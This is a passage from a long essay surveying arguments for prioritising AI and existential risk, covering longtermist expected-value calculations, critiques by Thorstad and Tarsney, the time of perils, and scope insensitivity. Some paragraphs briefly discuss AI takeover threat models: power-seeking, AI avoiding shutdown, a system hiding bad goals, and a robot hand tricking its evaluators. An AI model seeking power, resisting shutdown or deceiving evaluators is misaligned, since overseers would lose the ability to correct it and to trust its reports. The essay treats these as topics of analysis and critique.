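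Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord coined the term "existential hope" in 2015 for the chance of something extremely good happening. They called an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future an "existential eucatastrophe". With MacAskill's numbers, an event that raised F from 10% to 20% would double the value of the future, whereas removing all risk of extinction would increase it by only a quarter.

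It is much less clear how anyone could bring about such an event. MacAskill suggests preventing small groups from using AI to seize power, giving advanced AI good values as well as making it accept correction, and settling the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space before it is too late. He guesses that such work is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but probably harder to make progress on, so he claims only that the two are of roughly similar priority.

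## From large stakes to a priority on AI risk

The size of the future determines how much there is to lose. Making AI risk a priority on this basis requires multiplying that potential loss by how much a piece of work changes its probability, then comparing the result with what the same money could do elsewhere.

### Bostrom's two calculations

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom did this first with the 10^16 lives that he thought the Earth alone could support. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^-8, so reducing existential risk by that much is worth:

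- 10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

That is a hundred million lives or, in Bostrom's words, a hundred times the value of a million lives.

He then repeated the calculation for a future of digital minds. He gave the estimate of 10^52 lives only a 1% chance of being correct, and considered reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-20. He concluded that this was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. But his inputs give a much larger number:

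- 10^52 lives × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

The published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) quote it in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* without noting the error. Bostrom's conclusion would be the same with the corrected figure.

The first calculation is less cautious than it looks, because 10^16 is the number of people who could live if humanity lasted another billion years, and avoiding one catastrophe doesn't guarantee that. If the chance of lasting that long is 1%, and we ignore shorter futures, the gain falls from a hundred million lives to one million. Bostrom could reply that even a slight chance of settling space would more than make up the difference. On his numbers it would, but the calculation would then depend on space settlement, which it was meant to leave out.

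Bostrom wrote that one might therefore argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He also thought that the side effects of saving a billion lives on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. But he offered Maxipok, which says to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, only as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral ends.

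### What the multiplication assumes

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, set out the assumptions more fully. This doctoral thesis argues that what matters most, from a global perspective, is to do what is best for the course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years. It needs two factual premises: that humanity may survive that long, and that some of our actions can change its course in "not-ridiculously-small ways". It also makes four assumptions about value:

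- **Period Independence:** how well history goes overall depends on how well each period goes, and we can judge each period separately.
- **Additionality:** a period in which people live good lives goes better than one in which nothing of value happens.
- **Temporal Impartiality:** a period is worth the same whenever it happens.
- **Risk Neutrality:** a 1% chance of an outcome is worth 1% as much as the outcome.

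In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead acknowledges that if we relax such assumptions significantly, the far future matters much less and problems like health in poor countries become more pressing. He also recommends focusing on changes to humanity's long-run trajectory, which include improving the quality of the future as well as helping humanity survive.

Beckstead was well placed to bring the argument to donors. He had been director of research at Giving What We Can and sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute.

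Not every theory of value allows the multiplication. Suppose ten billion people all have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise their welfare to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, creating enough new people is better. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, favours helping the existing people no matter how many new people we could create, because adding people at 1.5 can never raise the average to 2.

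Tarsney and Thomas, who give this example, show that the disagreement shrinks once we count everyone whom our choice does not affect, such as past people, animals and perhaps aliens. If there are N of them with an average welfare of b, then adding n people with a welfare of w changes the average by:

- (w − b) × n ÷ (N + n)

As long as n is much smaller than N, doubling the number of new people nearly doubles the effect. N is large because trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals are alive at any one time. Tarsney and Thomas therefore think average utilitarians have much more reason to prevent extinction than it first appears, provided future lives are better than the average. But the gain can never exceed w − b. Once the future population is much larger than the background population, further growth adds almost nothing.

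### Greaves and MacAskill's version

Greaves and MacAskill argue that in our most important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years or so. This is easier to show than that the tiniest reduction in risk outweighs everything else. To support it, they look for at least one way of spending money that does far more expected good in the far future than the best near-term charity does in the near term.

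Their benchmark is again malaria nets, at 0.025 lives per $100, or about $4,000 per life. The table compares this with four ways of reducing existential risk, using three estimates of the expected number of future people:

| Lives saved per $100 | 10^14 future people | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey already carried out by NASA | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Search for the remaining asteroids over 10 km | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
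| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill consider 10^24 expected future lives a reasonable minimum, but include smaller numbers for readers who distrust claims about space settlement and digital minds. Even 10^14 does not require confidence that humanity will last, since the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper derives it from a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years with ten billion lives per century. At 10^14, AI is the only option in the table that still beats malaria nets.

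Proponents apply the same reasoning to individuals. If a billion dollars can reduce a risk, $10,000 can probably reduce it by at least a proportionate amount, since donors tend to fund the best opportunities first. They also argue that a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety research would do more expected good in AI safety.

### Why AI comes out ahead

In the table, reducing AI risk is about 5,000 times as cost-effective as reducing pandemic risk, mostly because of assumptions about cost. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 0.1% for an AI catastrophe is 22 times their estimate of 1 in 22,000 for extinction from a pandemic. The remaining factor of 250 comes from assuming that removing 1% of the risk would cost $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics.

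The two costs are hard to compare. The $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of what experts expected a general improvement in health systems to cost, whereas the $1 billion is a guess about carefully targeted AI work. Work aimed at the deadliest engineered pathogens might remove much of the difference in cost.

Many people who rank AI first think a catastrophe is much more likely than 0.1%. In 2020, Ord estimated the risk at 10%, the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would then lead to existential catastrophe. In a 2021 report, Joseph Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and outperform people in important areas, and a chance of over 10% that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by then.

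The median estimate was 5% both at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes and in a survey of 352 AI researchers published in 2018. The conference attendees had chosen to study catastrophes, which may have made them more pessimistic, but this is less of a concern with the AI researchers. All these numbers predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how AI became the top priority than of how dangerous it is now.

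Shulman and Thornley give two reasons for caution about such surveys. Researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded, and forecasters have underestimated AI progress. By June 2022, AI performance on two of four benchmarks had exceeded the 90% range of forecasts made ten months earlier. Forecasts of AI can therefore be badly wrong, but we can't infer the likelihood of a catastrophe from faster progress by itself.

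Bostrom points out that when an analysis finds that a risk is extremely small, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis is flawed. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate.

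80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* describes a survey in which over 30% of Americans put the chance of human extinction within 50 years at less than 1 in 10 million. At 1 in 10 million, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people alive today is 800, and extinction would hardly deserve attention for their sake. But if 10^16 future lives are also at stake, the expected loss is a billion lives.

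### Can more money lower the risk?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute. He thought its account of the danger relied on too many specific assumptions, and asked why developers could not build AI as a tool that provides information and leaves people to act on it. He also doubted that the institute was the right organization to reduce the risk. He was not persuaded by the argument that, with stakes so high, even a small chance of success would justify a donation. Most advocates now reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. This answers only part of his criticism, because even a likely catastrophe does not justify funding an organization that cannot help prevent it.

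Karnofsky later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk and helped lead Open Philanthropy. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote their paper in 2021, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation that focused on risks from superintelligent AI, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. This neglect is crucial to their argument, because the first people to work on a problem can usually make the most progress. Greaves and MacAskill are not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the most valuable long-term work.

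The field has since become less neglected. According to *Democratising Risk*, philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions that focus on existential risk. More money probably makes the next dollar less useful, though it does not make AI less dangerous. Greaves and Tarsney think the usual arguments for longtermism establish only a limited view, not the more expansive one on which the far future would still determine nearly all our choices after substantial investment.

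If future people count, work on AI risk can do more good than malaria nets even if it lowers the risk only slightly. A billion dollars spent on nets saves about 250,000 lives. With 10^14 future lives at stake, a billion dollars spent on AI risk would save as many in expectation if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument fails under some assumptions. If the risk is only 0.001% and a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of it, the reduction is 1 in 10 billion, and the nets save more lives in expectation.

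They consider that combination unreasonable but accept that others will disagree. If no project looks promising now, they suggest paying for research to find one or investing the money until one appears. This suggestion makes it harder to object that nobody knows what to do, but it depends on the research finding something useful and on whoever controls the money later spending it well.

### Counting only people alive now

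With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million expected deaths, more than the number who die each year from all causes. Saving that many people with malaria nets would cost about $320 billion, if nets stayed equally effective at that scale. Counting only people alive today, a billion dollars spent on AI risk therefore does more good than the same amount spent on nets if it reduces extinction risk by more than about 0.003 percentage points.

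Governments usually value lives by how much citizens will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Shulman and Thornley use this method to assess ten years of American spending on biosecurity, nuclear safety and AI safety, at a total cost of less than $400 billion. They assume that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then runs:

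1. At least five out of every nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the spending saves about 180,000 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

Even on these cautious assumptions, the benefits exceed the costs. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the plan would still be worth its cost if only they counted. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

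The weakest input is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our evidence about the present, and claim that spending $400 billion would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. That may be true, but it's a judgement, and on their cautious assumptions the spending would not be worth it if the reduction were less than 0.06 percentage points.

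AI accounts for only about $10 billion of the plan, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. At the cautious values, the AI spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points over the decade. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century implies about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to eliminate about 1/650 of that risk.

Cost-benefit analysis also sets a limit on spending. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the United States should pay up to about $6.5 trillion to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A government that accepted the astronomical argument would always have a reason to spend more. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, a reduction of one percentage point is worth a trillion lives, and saving that many at $4,000 each would cost $4 quadrillion, dozens of times the world's annual income.

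Shulman and Thornley suggest that such a government might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies with even a very small chance of causing extinction. It could also build underground colonies, permanently cut off from the rest of the world, whose residents would train to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts. They argue that voters would never tolerate this, and that governments could reduce existential risk almost as much by funding only what passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

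Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley leave longtermists a smaller role, which is to persuade people to pay for refuges or other measures that mainly benefit future generations. If they succeed, governments should provide those measures. This seems a reasonable compromise, since voters can care about their descendants without agreeing to unlimited sacrifices for them.

### If the case for AI catastrophe is weaker

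All of these calculations depend on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges a common argument that it is likely, namely that capable AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objects that an agent can find something useful for its goals without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught. Showing that AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe in this way requires showing that many systems would seek power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity.

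A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues seems to support the case for AI risk. It considers an agent that can shut down or move to a place where it has more options. If we rearrange the rewards for the outcomes in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the place with more options as favour shutting down. But Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over the world. We could also replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would go there.

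Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that training does not give an AI system its goals at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street and only a few ways to help her, but that doesn't make a well-brought-up person likely to harm her. This is a good reason not to infer a high probability of catastrophe from the number of possible bad goals, though how reassuring it is depends on how well training works.

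Thorstad's evidence is weaker here. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system can give the right answer without acting on it, and Thorstad accepts that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. Shulman and Thornley mention a robot hand that learned to trick human evaluators into thinking it was completing its task. As Thorstad says of such examples, this falls far short of disempowering humanity.

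Thorstad concludes that doubts about AI catastrophe may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. How much more depends on how many future lives are counted. Suppose that the risk is 10%, as Ord estimated, and that spending a billion dollars on AI safety removes 1% of that risk. If only people alive now count, the risk would have to be about 30 times smaller for malaria nets to do as much good with the same money. If 10^14 future lives count, it would have to be 400,000 times smaller, and if 10^24 do, four quadrillion times smaller. Thorstad's criticism therefore threatens the case for AI safety based on people alive now more than the case based on astronomical numbers of future lives.

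A lower probability of an AI catastrophe could still change which existential risk comes first, because a pandemic that caused extinction would mean losing the same future. If a billion dollars removed an equal share of either risk, then on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending it on AI would be only 22 times as valuable as spending it on pandemics. Pandemics would take priority if the chance of an AI catastrophe were below 1 in 22,000.

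## Whether reducing risk now secures the distant future

Calculations in favour of AI safety work count the lives that could follow if humanity avoids an AI catastrophe, but something else might kill everyone a century or two later. The argument therefore also needs the premise, which advocates often leave unstated, that a civilization that gets through the present danger has a real chance of surviving for a very long time. Ord puts the total existential risk for the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years.

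### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad uses a simple model of Ord's to show how much depends on this premise. Suppose that each century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

- v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as one century.

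Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, while later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r. Every term in the sum contains that chance once, so the total becomes:

- v(1 − (1 − f)r) ÷ r

Subtracting the original value leaves a gain of f × v. If r is 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 4.1. Removing this century's risk altogether would raise it only to 5, because the risk in each later century would still be 20%.

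The gain from cutting the risk by a given fraction f is the same whether the risk is high or low. If f is instead an absolute reduction, the gain is f × v ÷ r, so the same reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 50 years of human life when the risk is 2%, but only 5 years when it is 20%. On this model, arguing that humanity is in great danger weakens the case for astronomical value.

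AI safety work can still be a good use of money. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, spending a billion dollars removes 1% of a 0.1% risk from AI. With ten billion lives per century and a total risk of 20% per century, that saves an expected 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as malaria nets. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, it saves five. But these benefits are only about six times as large as the benefits to people alive today, whereas assuming 10^14 future lives made them more than 10,000 times as large.

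Later centuries might be worth more than ours. This table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, in multiples of the present century's value, if value grows with the number of centuries that have passed, or with its square or cube:

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
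| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth would be roughly cubic if settlers started now and spread in every direction at a constant speed. Even cubic growth gives a modest result at 20% risk.

However, none of these growth paths allows for a sudden jump, which could make even a short future astronomically large. Bostrom estimated that computers around one star could run 10^25 minds at once. If people built them two centuries from now, the following century would contain about a million billion times as many lives as ours. Even at 20% risk per century, humanity would have a 64% chance of reaching that century.

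### The time of perils

Most advocates expect the risk to fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

- f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s) ÷ s

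The first term cannot exceed one century's value. The second is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be enormous. The table gives the value of a 10% cut when r is 20%, again in centuries. The last row extends Thorstad's calculation to a risk low enough for humanity to survive another billion years on average.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
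|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 160,000 | 27,000 | 2,900 | 3.7 |

(The 16 in the second row matches Thorstad's formula and table, though his text gives 160.) The period of high risk has to be short as well as temporary. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. If that daily risk lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway, and may do better to enjoy the time they have.

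Some writers expect space settlement to end the perils, since a disaster on one planet would not affect the others. If ten worlds each had an independent 20% risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. But if just 1% of the catastrophes could spread to every world, that chance would stay above 0.2%. Thorstad points out that settlement protects mainly against natural disasters such as asteroids, and Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that conquers the Earth and is then "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settling other star systems might offer better protection, but not for thousands of years. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) criticizes Thorstad's argument but shares the worry behind it, and suspects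 that humanity will not last without "a real game-changer".

Others hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent and suggests it may become patient, prudent and united. Thorstad asks how much any of these virtues could achieve. A world government would represent at most about twenty times as many people as some large countries do now, so it might care twenty times as much about preventing extinction, whereas cutting the risk from 20% to one in ten million would be a two-million-fold reduction. In Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety and the risk falls towards zero, but only if they divide their resources optimally. The model also treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth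 could be used to direct one towards it.

A safe superintelligence is a more plausible solution. It might detect engineered pathogens early, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Thorstad mentions this possibility only in a footnote, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since many of the people he argues against expect superintelligence within decades.

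If they are right, AI is both a leading danger and the most likely protection against all the others. That also raises the value of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone before the superintelligence exists. But an AI able to prevent every catastrophe would need enormous power, and any serious fault in its values might be permanent.

In the online discussion of Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, a commenter asked why longtermists who are very pessimistic about making AI safe don't donate to malaria charities instead. If AI is the last major threat to humanity's survival, their pessimism is no reason to switch, because raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds as much value as raising it from 90% to 91%. Pessimism weakens their case only if they expect more such threats afterwards.

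### Mistakes in the moral mathematics

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. (*Ethics* published a later version in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.) Thorstad first challenges Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. The reduction is larger than it sounds because it applies to the cumulative risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists believe it is now, and people today have little control over the risk in a distant century.

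The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything that the work does not address. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes. They assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. Thorstad recalculates their results with a total existential risk of 20% per century, then supposes that the spending helps only in the present century:

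| Chance of biological extinction per century | Original cost per life-year | With background risk | Also limited to this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so biosecurity has no advantage over them in any row of the last column. This correction matters less for AI, because AI makes up about 60% of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, so cutting AI risk by a tenth is worth about 60% as much as cutting all existential risk by a tenth.

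Thorstad's third topic is population dynamics. Longtermists often calculate how many people a planet or galaxy could support, but people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could feed. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, compared with more than five in 1965. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no catastrophe. MacAskill, by comparison, described a future of 5 × 10^16 people on Earth. If 25 billion people are yet to be born and eight billion are alive now, AI safety work would save 0.033 lives per $100 under Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, only slightly more than malaria nets.

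Low birth rates may not last for thousands of years, though, because groups that have more children could come to make up most of the population. Thorstad replies that these groups' birth rates are falling too and that children often don't share their parents' wish for large families. The projection is also of little use for predicting the number of digital minds, which could copy themselves in moments. Thorstad accepts that a digital population designed to expand might come much closer to filling the available space.

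### How many zeros can the argument lose?

Most replies to Thorstad appeal to uncertainty. Suppose the best case in the time of perils table, with two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in ten million per century, has only a 1% chance of being right. A 10% cut in present risk is then worth 1,600 centuries in expectation, compared with 0.1 if the danger never passes. In the discussion that Mathers started, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, made a similar argument about population. He argued that a very large population is not vanishingly unlikely, because many people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no clearly opposed group is trying to prevent it.

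Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeros". He says that defenders of the argument answer each objection by conceding some powers of ten and saying the future is still enormous, but that they cannot do this indefinitely. Conceding eight powers of ten for population and nine for the time of perils would reduce 10^24 lives to ten million, far fewer than are alive today. The same concessions would still leave 10^41 lives from an estimate of 10^58.

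Thorstad is right that the concessions add up, but concessions this large are hard to justify. Conceding nine zeros would mean giving the time of perils hypothesis a one in a billion chance of being true. Thorstad has shown that some popular arguments for the hypothesis are weak, but not that it is almost certainly false.

Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, questioned whether preventing extinction now contributes much to lasting safety. The easiest way to avoid extinction this year may be to postpone it until next year. The challenge is fair because the usual calculations multiply a near-term reduction in risk by the value of the whole future without modelling how that reduction would secure that future.

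### How long an effect has to last

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calculates how quickly an action's effects can fade before the far future stops dominating the decision. Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes provide 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilization exists a thousand years from now, but later events can cancel this advantage. The civilization might die out anyway, or another might have arisen in its place had it not survived. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the advantage survives for t more years is e^(−rt).

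Tarsney deliberately assumes that a million dollars achieves very little. If everyone on Earth worked on survival for a thousand years, the chance of success would surely rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14. Even so, if civilization then spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star, existential risk work does more good as long as r is below about 0.0135% per year, which means the effect has to last about 7,400 years on average.

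If civilization instead stays on Earth with six billion people, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on the same figures. But the result depends heavily on how much the money reduces the risk. The notes to the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* include a more optimistic estimate by Benjamin Todd, which implies that a million dollars reduces the risk by at least 10^-7. With that figure, the effect would have to last only 17 years, even on Earth. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

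Uncertainty about r again strengthens the longtermist's case. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 0.1% per year and a 1% chance that it is 0.001%. If civilization spreads to other stars, existential risk work does about 1/3,000 as much good as public health in the first case, but over 30,000 times as much in the second. Weighted by these probabilities, it does about 300 times as much good.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximizes expected value. But on some plausible views about the world, nearly all of that value comes from minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Someone who refuses to act on such probabilities (Tarsney has separately proposed a rule based on stochastic dominance) may reach a different conclusion.

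### Cluelessness

Tarsney's models assume that we know which action makes survival more likely. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for the worry that we have no idea whether our actions will make the distant future better or worse. In one of Thorstad's examples, a driver might run over the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent, and that government might have been good or bad.

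Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness in 2016. Sometimes we have no more reason to expect a good effect than a bad one, so the possibilities cancel out. In harder cases we have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. AI safety work may be one of the harder cases, because it can prevent disasters but can also make companies confident enough to build more powerful systems sooner.

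Suppose the evidence is consistent with AI risk work doing anything from lowering extinction risk by two in a million to raising it by one in a million. With 10^16 lives at stake, the expected effect ranges from 20 billion lives saved to 10 billion lost. A larger future increases both figures but is not evidence for either. Someone can still choose a best guess within the range and maximize expected value, but critics consider the choice arbitrary.

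There is little reason to think experts can forecast far enough ahead to settle such questions. Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of expert political forecasts declined towards chance within five years. Nobody has a good collection of forecasts about events more than a century away.

Preventing extinction may be easier to assess than most attempts to influence the future. Trammell, another participant in the 2025 discussion, used Greaves and MacAskill's example of asteroid monitoring to argue that donors have at least one good longtermist option. Others objected that longtermists mostly fund AI work and disagree about what reduces AI risk. The asteroid example may answer the philosophical claim that nobody can predictably improve the far future, but it does not show that any particular AI project will do so.

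Thorstad thinks his three corrections are evidence of cluelessness, because if people overlooked these factors, they have probably overlooked others. Mathers replies that the missing factors could also make the future larger, and that Thorstad has probably not looked as hard for factors of that kind.

### Are we too early for a vast future?

About 100 billion people have lived so far. If the future contains 10^30 lives, Newberry's central estimate, we are among the very first people who will ever exist. By the doomsday argument, which Leslie defended, finding ourselves so early is evidence against such a future.

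Suppose we start out 99% confident that there will be 200 billion people in total and 1% confident that there will be 10^30. The chance of the larger population adds 10^28 expected lives before the doomsday adjustment, but only about two billion after it. Raising the 10^30 to 10^58 would still add only about two billion.

A common reply is that your existence is evidence for a large population, since you are more likely to exist if there are more people. This exactly cancels the doomsday adjustment. But Bostrom pointed out that if one of two competing physical theories implied a trillion times as many observers, the same reasoning would let a philosopher declare it almost certainly true without waiting for an experiment. Both ways of reasoning have uncomfortable implications, and philosophers have not agreed on an alternative.

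The simulation argument raises a related doubt. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none that can run them choose to, or we are almost certainly living in one. If we are in a simulation, someone might switch it off long before our descendants reach the stars, and we would then not have the influence over a vast future that we appear to have.

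The discount depends on how many simulations there are. If one in a billion future lives is a simulation of someone living in our period, a future of 10^52 lives contains 10^43 simulated people. Only about 10^10 people are real, so our chance of being real is about 10^-33. Multiplying this by 10^52 leaves about 10^19 expected lives. A larger future gives the same result, because it contains proportionally more simulations. Brian Tomasik, who made a similar argument in 2016, added that helping people now may do more good than it seems, because everyone making the same choice in a simulation would help too. Still, 10^19 is a thousand times Bostrom's estimate for a billion years on Earth, so the discount is decisive only if simulations of our time are much more common than one in a billion.

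MacAskill has questioned whether ours is an unusually influential time. If humanity lasts for ten million centuries and we have no special information, the chance that this century is the most influential is one in ten million. Later people may also know more about how to improve the future, which would be a reason to save money for them to spend.

Early centuries differ from later ones because extinction now would prevent every later century. People living after a safe superintelligence had ended such dangers would have much less to prevent. A low starting probability is also no reason to ignore strong evidence. Someone who had a one in ten million chance of winning the lottery is still right to believe they won after checking the ticket. The evidence that AI will decide the long-run future this century is much harder to check than a lottery ticket.

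## Scope insensitivity and "shut up and multiply"

Many people can follow the arithmetic of the astronomical-stakes argument and still not feel that 10^52 lives matter more than 10^16. Advocates often reply that this is no evidence against the argument, because people's concern hardly rises with the number of lives or animals at stake, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. They conclude that people should set their feelings aside and calculate.

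### Paying to save birds

The experiment that advocates cite most often grew out of the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists can put a price on such harm by contingent valuation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as a survey method for estimating how much people value things simply because they exist. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test the method.

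In 1991, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area. The questionnaire described migrating waterfowl dying in ponds of waste oil in the Central Flyway, a migration route far from Atlanta. It asked for the most that the shopper's household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire nets. Each shopper received one of three versions at random, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save:

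| Birds saved each year | Share of the flyway's birds, as shoppers read it | Usable answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

People offered only 10% more on average to save a hundred times as many birds, so the amount offered per bird fell from four cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

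The result is less clear than its fame suggests. The team excluded 29% of the answers, mostly because they weren't numbers or because the shopper seemed to be protesting against the question. The remaining answers ranged from $0 to $1,550, which makes a modest difference between groups hard to detect. The team estimated that its samples would have to be at least twice as large for the differences it observed to be statistically significant. One of its two statistical models put the average at about $80 for each of the smaller numbers and $123 for the largest, a marginally significant difference, but the team preferred the other model because it fitted the data better. Shoppers may also have paid more attention to the percentages than to the numbers, and "much less than 1%" sounds similar to "less than 1%".

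### What economists count as a large enough response

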